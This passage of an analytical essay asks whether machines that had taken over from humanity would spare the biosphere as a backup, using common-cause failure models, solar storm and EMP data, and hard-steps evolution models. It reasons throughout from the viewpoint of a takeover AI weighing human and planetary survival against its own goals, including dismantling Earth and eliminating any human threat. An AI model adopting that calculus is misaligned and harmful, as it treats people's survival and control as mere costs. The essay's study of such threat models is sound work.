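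Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several copies of a system because they share a weakness. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, explains how to guard against this in *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023). Redundancy means having more components than the job needs, so that the system still works if one fails. Diversity means that the components also differ, so that a single cause is less likely to stop them all. For example, Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors use machines called circulators to drive gas through the core. If a power cut stops every circulator, natural convection can still move the gas because it needs no electricity.

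Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of these failures, starting with a 1975 report on reactor safety. The simplest way to calculate their effect is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables every copy. If each of two copies fails with probability q, and a fraction β of failures have a common cause, the chance that both fail is about

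$$P \approx \beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^2$$

Suppose each of two copies fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause that disables both. The common cause then disables both copies 0.1% of the time. Each copy also fails by itself 0.9% of the time, so separate failures coincide 0.0081% of the time. Together, these mean both copies fail about 0.11% of the time, which is about eleven times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

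A third identical copy would hardly help. The chance of three separate failures at once is less than one in a million, but the common cause would still disable all three 0.1% of the time. ONR therefore tells its inspectors not to accept unrealistic claims of reliability for systems with many copies.

Now suppose that engineers replace the second copy with a different kind of device that shares none of the first one's weaknesses. Even if this device fails 5% of the time, five times as often as the copy it replaced, both fail together only 0.05% of the time, less than half the rate for two identical copies. The device could fail almost 11% of the time before an identical copy became the better choice. The backup argument relies on the fact that a less reliable backup can be worth more than an identical copy if it fails for different reasons.

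ONR lists three main links that make components fail together: a shared supply, such as electricity or cooling water; a shared location; and shared characteristics, such as a working principle. Life and machines work very differently, so a computer virus cannot infect a tree. But machines that stayed on Earth would share a location with life, and a large enough asteroid could destroy both. They might also share an energy supply, since dust that blocked the Sun would deprive both solar panels and leaves of light. Life is therefore a backup only against substrate-specific catastrophes, which destroy machines but spare living things.

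### When would the biosphere be worth keeping as a backup?

Machines would have to compare this benefit with the cost of leaving the biosphere alone. As a backup, it is worth keeping if

$$h \times r \times g > c$$

Here h is the chance that a disaster destroys the machines and any other backups they have while life survives, and r is the chance that surviving life then rebuilds a machine civilisation. The term g is the share of the old civilisation's goals that the new one would serve, and c is the share of everything the machines could achieve that they would give up by sparing the biosphere.

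Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates pi shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the machine expects to calculate N digits in total if it uses up the biosphere, and cN fewer if it spares the biosphere. If it spares the biosphere, there is a probability of h × r that a disaster destroys the machine and life builds a replacement, which calculates gN digits. Sparing the biosphere therefore yields more digits on average if hrgN > cN, which simplifies to hrg > c. This assumes that the machine values every digit equally, regardless of when it is calculated or by whom.

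The value of g depends on whether the new AI would have the same goals as the old one. Vinge argued that people would build AI again, but not that it would share those goals. If the old AI calculated pi and the new one counted grains of sand, g would be zero and the backup would be worthless to the old AI. The Hugging Face posts do not address this problem, because they describe any later superintelligence as the first one "re-emerging". A machine that valued its own survival would have reason to keep the backup only if it regarded an AI built a million years later as itself.

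Nobody knows the real values, so this example uses invented ones: h = 0.001, r = 0.1 and g = 0.01. Their product is 0.000001, or one in a million, so machines should spare the biosphere only if doing so reduces what they could achieve by less than a millionth. If any one of the three numbers is ten times too high, the product is too. A millionth would be very little for machines confined to Earth, but it might be enough if they could use the resources of many other planets and stars.

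Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, makes a similar comparison for people. Turchin admits that their usefulness to an AI is small and speculative, but argues that the atoms in their bodies are worth even less to it. Turchin estimates that a space habitat for all of humanity would take less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the solar system. Preserving the whole Earth would mean giving up much more material, because the planet contains about half of the solid material in the inner solar system. Turchin still recommends preserving it, partly for the information it holds, but a machine that preserved life only as a backup could keep the people and dismantle the planet.

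The formula also leaves out the danger that people might turn on the machines. A. Nobody warns that an AI might find even a negligible threat intolerable. In the invented example, keeping people would not be worthwhile if it added more than a one-in-a-million chance that the machines lost everything. Forests and beetles pose no such threat, but rebuilding from them would take far longer because an intelligent species would have to evolve first.

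### Couldn't machines back themselves up?

Machines could insure themselves more directly. They could seal robots, tools, chips and copies of their software in a vault deep underground or on the Moon, disconnected from any network, and set the vault to restart if signals from the rest of civilisation stopped. Vinge similarly thought self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth were humanity's best hope of long-term survival, because he worried that it was running only one "perilously narrow experiment" on Earth.

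A vault would have a much higher r and g than life, because it could restart quickly and the machines inside would still have the old goals. With the invented value of h, a vault that worked only half the time would be worth 0.001 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.0005, which is 500 times as much as life. So machines would have good reason to build the vault first, and life would matter only if the vault failed as well. If an isolated vault cut h from one in a thousand to one in a billion, life would add 0.000000001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one part in a trillion.

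*ASI Ad astra* replies that stored backups are useful in the short term but not over geological time. This is probably true of a vault that nobody maintains, but a working civilisation could replace the contents every few decades. If it collapsed, the vault would need to last only until the civilisation restarted. The post also suggests that machines would do most of their work in space. They would then lose less by sparing the Earth, but one disaster would be less likely to destroy them all, which undermines the post's case for keeping life as a backup.

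A better reply questions the figure of one in a billion. To reduce h that far, the vault could fail only once in every million disasters in which machines needed it. They could not test it against a million real disasters, so they would have to rely on an argument that it would work, and the argument might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when an estimated risk is very small. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

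$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The real risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues suspect that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as papers in leading journals.

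A flaw can also exist in many copies without anyone noticing. Ord and colleagues mention a fault in Intel's Pentium chip that affected 3 to 5 million processors, and a bug in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in searches of very large lists. A vault might contain a similar flaw that did no harm until the machines tried to restart. If every vault had the same design, building more would not solve the problem.

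If the chance of a hidden flaw raises h to one in a million, life adds one part in a billion. That is a thousand times more than the earlier estimate for machines with a vault, but a thousand times less than life would add if they had no vault.

Machines could then create diversity without biology by building vaults with different chips and separately written software. Suppose two vaults each rely on an argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated. The chance that both arguments are flawed would be one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, h would fall to about two in a billion, and life would add only two parts in a trillion.

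The argument depends on whether one civilisation could build vaults whose flaws were unrelated. Its engineers might share theories, tools and mistaken beliefs, even if they worked in separate teams. Before the Ariane 5 accident, several organisations had agreed to leave the faulty calculation unprotected because they wrongly thought the number could never grow too large. Life evolved before anyone designed a machine, so it cannot have inherited a machine designer's mistakes. That is a reason for machines to keep life even if they also have several vaults. With these invented numbers, however, they should give up no more than about a billionth of what they could achieve in order to keep it.

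## Which catastrophes would destroy machines but spare life?

The solar flares and electromagnetic pulses that A. Nobody had in mind can damage electronics, but that damage falls far short of destroying every working machine on the planet.

### Solar storms

A solar eruption can produce a flare, a burst of light and X-rays that reaches the Earth in eight minutes. It can also throw out a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas that usually takes a day or more to arrive and can cause a magnetic storm if it hits the Earth. Some eruptions send out a burst of fast protons, called a particle storm.

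The magnetic storm of September 1859 disrupted telegraphs. Rapid changes in the Earth's magnetic field drive currents through long conductors such as power lines, and these currents can burn out transformers. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026), a report on the worst cases that Britain should plan for, puts the chance of another storm on this scale at 3 to 12% per decade. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) ranks storms in 1872 and 1921 as about equal in strength to the 1859 storm.

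An older report by the Royal Academy of Engineering expected such a storm to affect about 13 of Britain's grid transformers. According to Hapgood and colleagues, replacing one takes a month or two if the country has a spare, and much longer if it doesn't. A machine civilisation might therefore lose power in some regions for months, but it could prepare by keeping spares. The storm would not directly harm people or forests.

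Particle storms can be more dangerous to electronics. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) reviews the evidence from trees and ice for the largest ones. Fast protons create radioactive carbon when they hit the air, and trees absorb it. In 2012, researchers found about 1.2% more of this carbon than expected in a Japanese cedar's ring from the year 775. Because carbon already in the air dilutes any new supply, even this small rise implies a burst that made nearly four times as much radioactive carbon as cosmic rays normally make in a year. Researchers have since confirmed seven such storms in the past 15,000 years and found two more candidates, or roughly one every 1,500 years. The largest, in 12350 BC, was only 18% stronger than the one in 775, so the Sun may not be able to produce much stronger storms.

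The 1859 solar eruption may not have caused a particle storm. Only ten of the 31 largest magnetic storms since 1957 came within five days of a severe particle storm, according to *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints* (2026).

Vasilyev and colleagues think a repeat of the storm of 775 could instantly destroy most satellites, except perhaps those in low orbits near the equator. Electronics on the ground would be safer, because the atmosphere and the magnetic field block most of the particles. But Hapgood and colleagues estimate that a once-in-a-thousand-years storm would raise radiation at ground level to 1,000 times its normal level in London and 5,000 times in the north of Scotland. That radiation would cause many more errors in unprotected chips and could burn out some high-voltage devices.

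Radiation can also expose a weakness that many machines share. In November 2025, after one aircraft's malfunction revealed the problem, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that its A320 aircraft need for their flight controls. As many as 6,000 jets might have needed the same fix, according to *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025).

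Living things would suffer much less. Ancient societies did not notice the storms recorded in tree rings. The main danger is to the ozone layer, because the particles create nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone and let more ultraviolet light through. Arsenović, Rozanov and colleagues (2024), in *Global impacts of an extreme solar particle event*, simulated a storm about a hundred times stronger than the most powerful one scientists have directly observed. Ozone overhead fell by about 8% in the far north and 12% in the far south but hardly changed in the tropics, and ultraviolet light took three years to return to normal. *Global ozone loss following extreme solar proton storms* predicts a global loss of at most about 4% in its most extreme scenario.

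A solar storm would do more harm when the Earth's magnetic field is weak, as it occasionally is for centuries or millennia. When Arsenović and colleagues simulated a storm with no magnetic field, the rate at which sunlight damages DNA rose by 40 to 50%, and ultraviolet light stayed high for up to six years. That would probably cause more skin cancer and harm some ecosystems, but complex life has survived many periods when the field was weak.

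A storm like the one in 775 would therefore be close to the kind of catastrophe the backup argument depends on, since it would harm machines much more than life. But it would be over within hours or days, and ten metres of rock would stop nearly all the radiation that reached the ground. A machine civilisation could survive by keeping some machines underground, along with enough spare parts to repair the rest.

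### Could the Sun produce something worse?

Some stars produce superflares, which release far more energy than any flare astronomers have seen on the Sun. Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, looked for them in four years of data from the Kepler space telescope. They chose 56,450 stars with about the same temperature and brightness as the Sun, and left out stars known to spin much faster, since these are usually younger and more active. A program searched each star's data for sudden brightening, then checked the telescope's images to make sure the light came from that star. It found 2,889 superflares on 2,527 of the stars.

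Together, the observations amount to watching one star for about 220,000 years. They imply that a star like the Sun releases more than 10<sup>34</sup> ergs in a single flare about once a century. The strongest solar flare on record, in October 2003, released about a fourteenth of that.

Earlier studies found rates about a hundred times lower, which Vasilyev and colleagues attribute partly to the stars those studies left out. A star's rotation is hard to measure if its brightness varies as little as the Sun's, so studies that required a known rotation period excluded many of the stars most like the Sun.

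The survey may still not apply to the Sun. It acknowledges that the flaring stars may differ from the Sun in some way it didn't check. About 30% of them have a companion star, which might produce the flares itself or trigger them. At one superflare a century, the Sun would also have had more than a hundred in the past 12,000 years, but tree rings and ice show only a handful of extreme particle storms in that time. Either most superflares don't cause such storms, or the Sun has fewer superflares than these other stars.

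Other evidence is mixed. Herbst, Amazo-Gómez and Papaioannou (2025), in *Comparing the Sun to Sun-like stars*, re-examined 265 stars from an earlier survey and found only one that they could compare directly with the Sun. Gonzalez (2025), in *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context*, lists a low superflare rate among the Sun's unusual features. But *Empirical flare energy limits for the largest historical sunspots* (2026) calculates that a giant sunspot group seen in April 1947 could in principle have produced a superflare.

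Extrapolating from the Sun's own smaller flares doesn't settle the question either. The Kepler survey's extrapolation gives one superflare about every 240 years. The 2026 review by Vasilyev and colleagues cites another, based on the strongest X-ray flares, that gives fewer than one every million years.

The light from a superflare would do little harm on the ground. A flare of 10<sup>34</sup> ergs releases as much energy as the Sun normally gives off in 2.6 seconds, and the upper atmosphere would absorb much of it. The danger would come from particles and magnetised gas. Tree rings put an upper limit on the strength of particle storms over the past 15,000 years, but they don't record magnetic storms, so nobody can rule out one much worse than that of 1859. Such a storm would do most of its damage through long cables, which a vault with its own power supply wouldn't need.

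### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear bomb that explodes above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules. The electrons curve in the Earth's magnetic field and give off an intense burst of radio waves, which create high voltages in wires and circuits. In 1962, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. The pulse would not directly harm people, animals or plants.

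The most damaging part of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse reaches only places in direct line of sight of the explosion. A bomb detonated at a height of 400 kilometres would expose about 3% of the Earth's surface, so an attacker would need dozens of bombs to cover the planet. Nobody has used a nuclear explosion in war to create a pulse, and there is no good way to estimate how often such attacks might happen after machines took over. That would depend on whether people or rival machines still controlled nuclear weapons.

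Machines could prepare for an electromagnetic pulse more easily than for most attacks. A sealed metal enclosure blocks the radio waves, and surge protectors can guard the cables that enter it. Armed forces already protect some of their equipment this way. A pulse could still destroy unprotected industry across a continent, but it probably wouldn't reach a shielded vault underground.

### Failures that begin with the machines

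A fault in shared software could spread further than any electromagnetic pulse. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The hardware was undamaged, but many computers would not restart until a person went to each one and removed the faulty file. If a similar fault disabled every robot, there might be nobody left to repair them.

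A hostile program could be worse, because whoever wrote it could make it search for backups or delay its attack until it had reached them. Neither kind of failure would harm a forest. Small software failures are common, but none has ever disabled all the world's computers, so the odds can't be calculated from past cases. Machines could reduce the risk by installing updates in stages and keeping some systems disconnected. These precautions would fail only if the disconnected systems already contained the same flaw.

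Machines could also lose the ability to replace themselves. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If an earthquake or a war destroyed a supplier like this, existing robots would keep working for a while. If a tenth of the remaining robots wore out each year, half would be gone in less than seven years, and only about 4% would be left after thirty. Lee thought people might need decades to restart chip production from textbooks alone, and machines that took as long might not recover.

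But machines would have years of warning, and could use the time to build a replacement factory or go back to simpler chips. A civilisation that had planned ahead would already have a second factory elsewhere. This failure is most dangerous soon after a takeover, when machines might still rely on factories that humans had built to supply the world economy, few of which had duplicates.

War among machines is harder to guard against, since each side would try to destroy the other's backups. Such a war would spare life only if the machines fought with weapons such as hostile software or electromagnetic pulses. A nuclear war would kill many animals and plants too. One side would also usually win, so life would be needed as a backup only if the two sides destroyed each other.

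If AI systems repeatedly copied, retrained and redesigned themselves, small changes might accumulate until their goals were quite different from the original ones. This goal drift would leave the machines intact, but for a machine that cared about the original goals, it would be as bad as destruction. Life would be a poor remedy, because an AI rebuilt by living things might not share those goals either. A read-only copy of the original system would be more useful, provided later machines didn't delete it.

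### Disasters that machines would survive better

Some disasters would kill people and leave machines unharmed. A pandemic is the simplest example. A human virus could wipe out the only species known to be able to build computers, but it would not stop a self-sufficient robot or directly harm most other species. A loss of oxygen would kill nearly all animals, but machines would benefit because metal would rust more slowly. That loss is about a billion years away by Ozaki and Reinhard's estimate, unless machines cause it sooner.

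Machines might also cope better with an impact winter, in which dust from an asteroid impact blocks the sunlight. Solar panels would stop working, but nuclear reactors would keep running, and robots could switch themselves off until the dust settled, which large animals can't do. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, note that the impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 75% of species. The only land animals heavier than 25 kilograms that survived were a few cold-blooded ones. But about 90% of bony fish species survived, and life in the deep ocean was largely unaffected.

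A gamma-ray burst, a narrow beam of radiation from an exploding or colliding star, would also threaten life on land, mainly because it could destroy the ozone layer. The extra ultraviolet light would do little harm to machines underground. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) discusses an earlier calculation that these bursts are common enough to have eradicated life across much of the galaxy, and considers which complex species might survive one.

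### What would it take to sterilise the Earth?

Sloan and colleagues asked what could kill every living thing on the planet, not just people. They used tardigrades as their test. These tiny animals can survive a few minutes at 150 °C, decades at −20 °C, and radiation doses of 5,000 to 6,200 grays, about a thousand times what would kill a person. The deep ocean would shield them from radiation so well that the water would boil first. Sloan and colleagues therefore calculated how much energy it would take to heat all the oceans by 100 °C:

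$$E = M_o\,C\,\Delta T \approx 5.6 \times 10^{26}\ \text{joules}$$

Here M<sub>o</sub> is the mass of the oceans, C is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, and ΔT is the rise in temperature.

An asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> kilograms to deliver this much energy. Only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets are that massive. A supernova would have to be within about 0.13 light years, but the nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away and cannot explode. A gamma-ray burst would have to be within about 45 light years and point straight at the Earth, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10 billion per billion years.

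Asteroids are the largest of these risks, at no more than about 1 in 100,000 per billion years. Elsewhere the paper gives an overall risk of less than 1 in 10 million, which doesn't fit with its asteroid figure, but both numbers are tiny. According to the paper, however, a smaller impact might start a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapour traps heat and causes more water to evaporate. That could reduce the energy needed by a factor of about a hundred.

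Tardigrades are a questionable test of whether life would survive, because surviving great heat for a few minutes is different from living in a nearly boiling ocean for years. Microbes are a better test. Some grow at 122 °C around seabed vents, and others live so deep in rock that heat from the surface would take thousands of years to reach them. The conclusion that life is very hard to eradicate is therefore right, but mainly for microbes.

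| Catastrophe | How often | Machines | Microbes | People and large animals | Could prepared machines survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic storm like that of 1859 | 3–12% chance per decade | Regional blackouts | Unharmed | No direct harm | Yes |
| Particle storm like that of 775 | About once in 1,500 years | Most satellites lost, errors on the ground | Mostly unharmed | More ultraviolet light for about three years | Yes |
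| Superflare | Disputed: from once a century to less than once in a million years | Unknown, depends on particles and gas | Mostly unharmed | Probably limited harm | Probably |
| Electromagnetic pulses | No reliable estimate | Unprotected electronics fail | Unharmed | No direct harm | Yes, behind shielding |
| Shared software fault or hostile program | No reliable estimate | Possibly all disabled | Unharmed | No direct harm | Only if some lack the flaw |
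| Loss of chip supply | No reliable estimate | Slow decline | Unharmed | No direct harm | Yes, with a second supply |
| War among machines | No reliable estimate | Possibly all destroyed | Survive | Depends on the weapons | Usually, as the winners |
| Pandemic | Several per century, nearly all far short of extinction | Unharmed | Mostly unharmed | People at risk | Yes |
| Loss of oxygen | In about a billion years | Unharmed | Many survive | Die | Yes |
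| Severe impact winter | Roughly once in 100 million years | Solar power fails | Survive | Most large land animals die | Yes, with other power |
| Impact that boils the oceans | At most 1 in 100,000 per billion years | Destroyed on Earth | Perhaps survive in deep rock | Die | Only away from Earth |

### Is life hardier than machines?

Microbes are hardier than today's machines in most respects, but people often are not. A radiation dose of about 5 grays kills roughly half of untreated people, whereas many ordinary chips still work after 50 grays or more. People also need air, water and food, and they can't be switched off and stored for a century.

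Life's greater advantage is that it can recover from a few survivors. A bacterium contains everything it needs to copy itself. If a disaster killed all but one in a million bacteria, and the rest divided once a day, they would regain their old numbers in 20 days. If the same disaster struck 100 million robots, it would leave 100, probably too few to run the mines, power stations and chip factories needed to make more. Of the world's 8 billion people, about 8,000 would survive, and they might have descendants if enough of them could find each other.

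Life is much better at recovering from heavy losses than machines are, though this advantage could disappear if machines learned to build the tiny self-copying devices that Cotra imagined. But the organisms that recover most easily are also the furthest from being able to build a computer.

People could also die in a disaster that did not harm their bodies directly. If robots grew all their food and ran their water supply, a software fault that stopped the robots could kill them. Machines that kept people as a backup would have to let them farm and make tools for themselves, which would also make people harder to control. Wild forests and oceans don't have this weakness because they don't depend on machines.

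### What if machines spread across the solar system?

Machines with self-sufficient settlements on several planets and moons would be much less vulnerable to local disasters. An asteroid that boiled the Earth's oceans would not harm a settlement on Mars. An electromagnetic pulse or the loss of a factory would affect only one settlement, which the others could rebuild.

Solar storms would be more dangerous to settlements on the Moon and Mars than to machines on Earth, because the Moon and Mars lack Earth's thick air and strong magnetic field. But a solar eruption usually travels mainly in one direction, so it would be unlikely to hit every settlement at full strength. Machines could also shelter underground, as they could on Earth.

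People would find it harder to spread out. Dalla, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Radiation doses during extreme solar energetic particle events*, estimate that a storm like the one in 775 would give an aircraft crew near the pole about 0.4 sieverts, below the 0.7 at which radiation sickness begins. They put the dose in deep space at very roughly 100 times higher, which could kill astronauts even behind shielding equivalent to 11 centimetres of aluminium. A human colony would therefore be a more fragile backup than a robotic one unless its people lived underground too.

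Distance would give little protection against failures in shared software. A radio signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so a faulty update or hostile program could spread through the solar system in less than a day. A design flaw would already be in every copy the settlers took with them. War could also spread between planets, and goal drift might become more likely if distant settlements developed separately for centuries.

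Spreading out would therefore protect machines from most natural disasters, which they could survive anyway if prepared. The remaining dangers would mainly be ones that machines had created or carried with them. Life could survive most of these, although a hostile group of machines could also attack life on Earth.

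## Could surviving life rebuild a machine civilisation?

The chance that surviving life rebuilds a machine civilisation, r in the formula hrg > c, depends mostly on whether any people are left. In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) propose burying human DNA and records on the Moon for the next technological civilisation. They expect that civilisation in roughly 10,000 years if some people survive, and in roughly 100 million years if it has to come from a different line of animals. They think a date in between is less likely, because it would require a disaster that killed every person but spared the other great apes. A pandemic might kill only people, though many dangerous germs infect other species too.

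### If people survived

If the survivors lost both industry and farming and went back to hunting and gathering, their descendants would have to invent both again. Luisa Rodriguez considers how likely they would be to succeed in a draft from 2019 and 2020, later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Farming looks easy to reinvent, because people in several separate regions took it up at around the same time, after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. This suggests that they needed little more than a mild, steady climate.

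Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Perhaps it needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. But British methods spread so quickly that no other society had time to industrialise independently, so there would probably have been only one industrial revolution even if the conditions were common. Some historians think industrialisation nearly began in ancient Rome or in Song dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, but others think both societies lacked something essential. Rodriguez's best guess is that a farming society takes about 10,000 years on average to industrialise, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000.

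Survivors would inherit books, tools and engines to take apart, which Rodriguez estimates would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. Her best guess is that recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years, while her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Rodriguez turns these times into odds by assuming that only natural extinction could prevent a recovery. Judging by how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, she puts that risk at about 1 in 870,000 a year, which gives humanity a 97 to 99.99% chance of recovering. These odds are surely too high, because they leave out the possibility that people survive but never industrialise. She had become less optimistic by the time she posted the draft, and warned that parts of it were probably wrong. Her main worry was extreme climate change, which could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

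80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* cites another of her estimates, that humanity would have about a 90 to 97% chance of eventually recovering even if a nuclear war and the winter after it killed 99.99% of people, leaving about 800,000. The survivors would live in many scattered groups facing different conditions, so some groups would probably survive even if others died out. Engineers keep backups in separate places for the same reason.

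Jehn reviews the historical evidence in *How long until recovery after collapse* and is more doubtful. He estimates that going from hunting and gathering to established farming would take about 2,000 years, reaching a complex pre-industrial society another 2,500 (based on a study of 23 regional histories), and industrialising another 500. The total of about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assumes good conditions and no setbacks. Jehn thinks survivors would probably get back to pre-industrial levels but finds it "quite uncertain" whether they would get any further, partly because people have already used up much of the easily reached coal and metal.

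Rodriguez and Jehn therefore disagree most about the step that matters most for rebuilding a machine civilisation, because a society with only ploughs and windmills cannot make computer chips.

Survivors would probably find metal easier to get than fuel. Copper ore usually contains less than 1% copper, whereas the copper in an old cable is nearly pure, so a ruined city would be a richer source than most mines. Steel rusts, but rust is iron oxide, the main ingredient of most iron ore. Coal can't be reused once it has been burned. Survivors could smelt iron with charcoal, as some Brazilian ironworks still do, and get power from rivers. But making charcoal takes a lot of wood, so machines that kept people as a backup would also need to keep forests, soil and seeds for them.

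Knowledge would help more than leftover materials. Rodriguez, drawing on Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, explains that survivors could fertilise fields with wood ash, manure and crushed bones. If they also rotated their crops and made decent tools, one farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them for other work. In an interview with Gizmodo about his fiction, Vinge said that technical manuals and simply knowing what is possible would speed up a recovery. One of his characters has a library on the subject and skips whole stages of history on the way from medieval technology to spaceflight. Vinge was more cautious about real collapses, writing in the slides for his 2007 talk that "we know almost nothing" about cycles of collapse and recovery, and asking whether a full recovery is even possible.

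None of these estimates is about people who had lived under machines. Such people might never have grown their own food, and they would have to recover the tacit knowledge that chip factories depend on. But they would have better ruins to search, full of robots, solar panels and chips that still worked. They might not want to build AI again after losing the planet to it. Vinge thought they would, because it is in human nature, and over thousands of years he is probably right, since a ban would have to hold in every society that became capable of breaking it. For people who could already farm and make tools, an r of about a half seems a reasonable guess, which is five times the figure in the earlier invented example.

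### If intelligence had to evolve again

If no people survived, another species would have to evolve enough intelligence to build machines. Earth has produced one such species in about four billion years, and the planet will stay fit for plants and animals for perhaps one or two billion more. We can't infer from this one case that intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve on a planet like Earth.

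In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter explained why that does not follow. How fast intelligence evolves depends on biology, while how long a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so the two times have no obvious reason to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. On most planets, life would then die out before intelligence appeared, and nobody would be there to notice. Every intelligent species therefore finds itself on one of the rare planets where intelligence happened to evolve in time, usually late in the planet's life.

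Carter suggested that evolution has to pass through a few "hard steps". A hard step is a change that intelligent life cannot do without and that takes longer, on average, than the whole time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, calculates the chance of completing them all by multiplying together a contribution from each. If there are n steps with the same average waiting time τ, and the time available is T, the chance is roughly

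$$P \approx \frac{1}{n!}\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)^{n}$$

T/τ is the approximate chance that one step happens in time. Dividing by n! (2 for two steps, 6 for three and 24 for four) accounts for the steps having to happen in the right order.

The number of steps evolution would have to repeat depends on what survived. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most commonly suggested candidate steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the complex cells that make up all animals, plants and fungi, animals themselves, and humans. The table applies Carter's formula to this list, assuming purely for illustration that each step takes 10 billion years on average and that a billion years remain.

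| What survives | What would have to evolve again | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Complex animals | Human-like intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Plants, fungi and single complex cells | Animals and intelligence | 1 in 200 |
| Bacteria, including those that make oxygen | Complex cells, animals and intelligence | 1 in 6,000 |
| Only microbes deep in rock | All of these and oxygen-making photosynthesis | 1 in 240,000 |

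The hardiest organisms would therefore have to repeat the most evolutionary steps. On these figures, life would be about 24,000 times less likely to produce another intelligent species if only underground microbes survived a disaster than if complex animals did.

Carter's model also gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. If there were n steps, the time left after the last one should on average be the planet's whole habitable life divided by n + 1. Carter first assumed that life could last as long as the Sun does in its present form, about five billion more years, which suggested only one or two steps. Later climate models cut the remaining time to about a billion years, which raised estimates to four, five or six. The longest of the recent forecasts, 1.87 billion years, would lower the estimate to about two, so the evidence for any particular number is weak.

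### How improbable was intelligence?

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimated the waiting times from the dates of four events: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. It started from the assumption that each step could take, on average, anything from the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10 billion billion years, with each tenfold range equally likely. It then updated these odds using the dates, and corrected for the fact that only planets where every step succeeded have anyone to do the calculation.

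Without the dates, the model gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence. Adding the dates reduced that probability to 0.03%.

This result depends heavily on the longest average wait assumed for each step. The dates make very short waits unlikely, because each step would then have happened sooner. But they fit an average wait of 100 billion years about as well as one of a billion billion, since in either case only a lucky planet would have observers. With three steps and a limit of about 40 billion years on each, the model would give a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence is better than one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unrealistically low, and they may be right, but we can't determine this from the fossil record.

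They also say they would change their minds if, for example, a second form of life with a separate origin were discovered. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* notes that their conclusion would also fail if life began within about 10 million years of Earth becoming habitable.

However, their conclusion is about planets starting without life, and most of that improbability would not matter to a machine civilisation on Earth. If animals survived, life, complex cells and sex would not have to arise again. Only the last step would need repeating, though it might still be very hard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention the possibility that human language depends on an unlikely combination of genetic changes that were useless separately, in which case natural selection could not have built language gradually.

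Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They do not claim to have disproved Carter's model, but they offer other reasons why a step might seem to have happened only once. One is that evidence of other occurrences may have disappeared. All the chloroplasts in plants and algae seemed to come from a single event over a billion years ago, when a complex cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium. Biologists then realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know that it had happened twice.

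Another reason is that the first species to manage a step may stop others from following. It can take all the food and space, or change the planet so much that the step becomes impossible. Humans might have done this to their rivals. Crows and octopuses use tools, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If people were the obstacle, their disappearance would give other species a chance. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* argues more generally that some disasters may help in this way.

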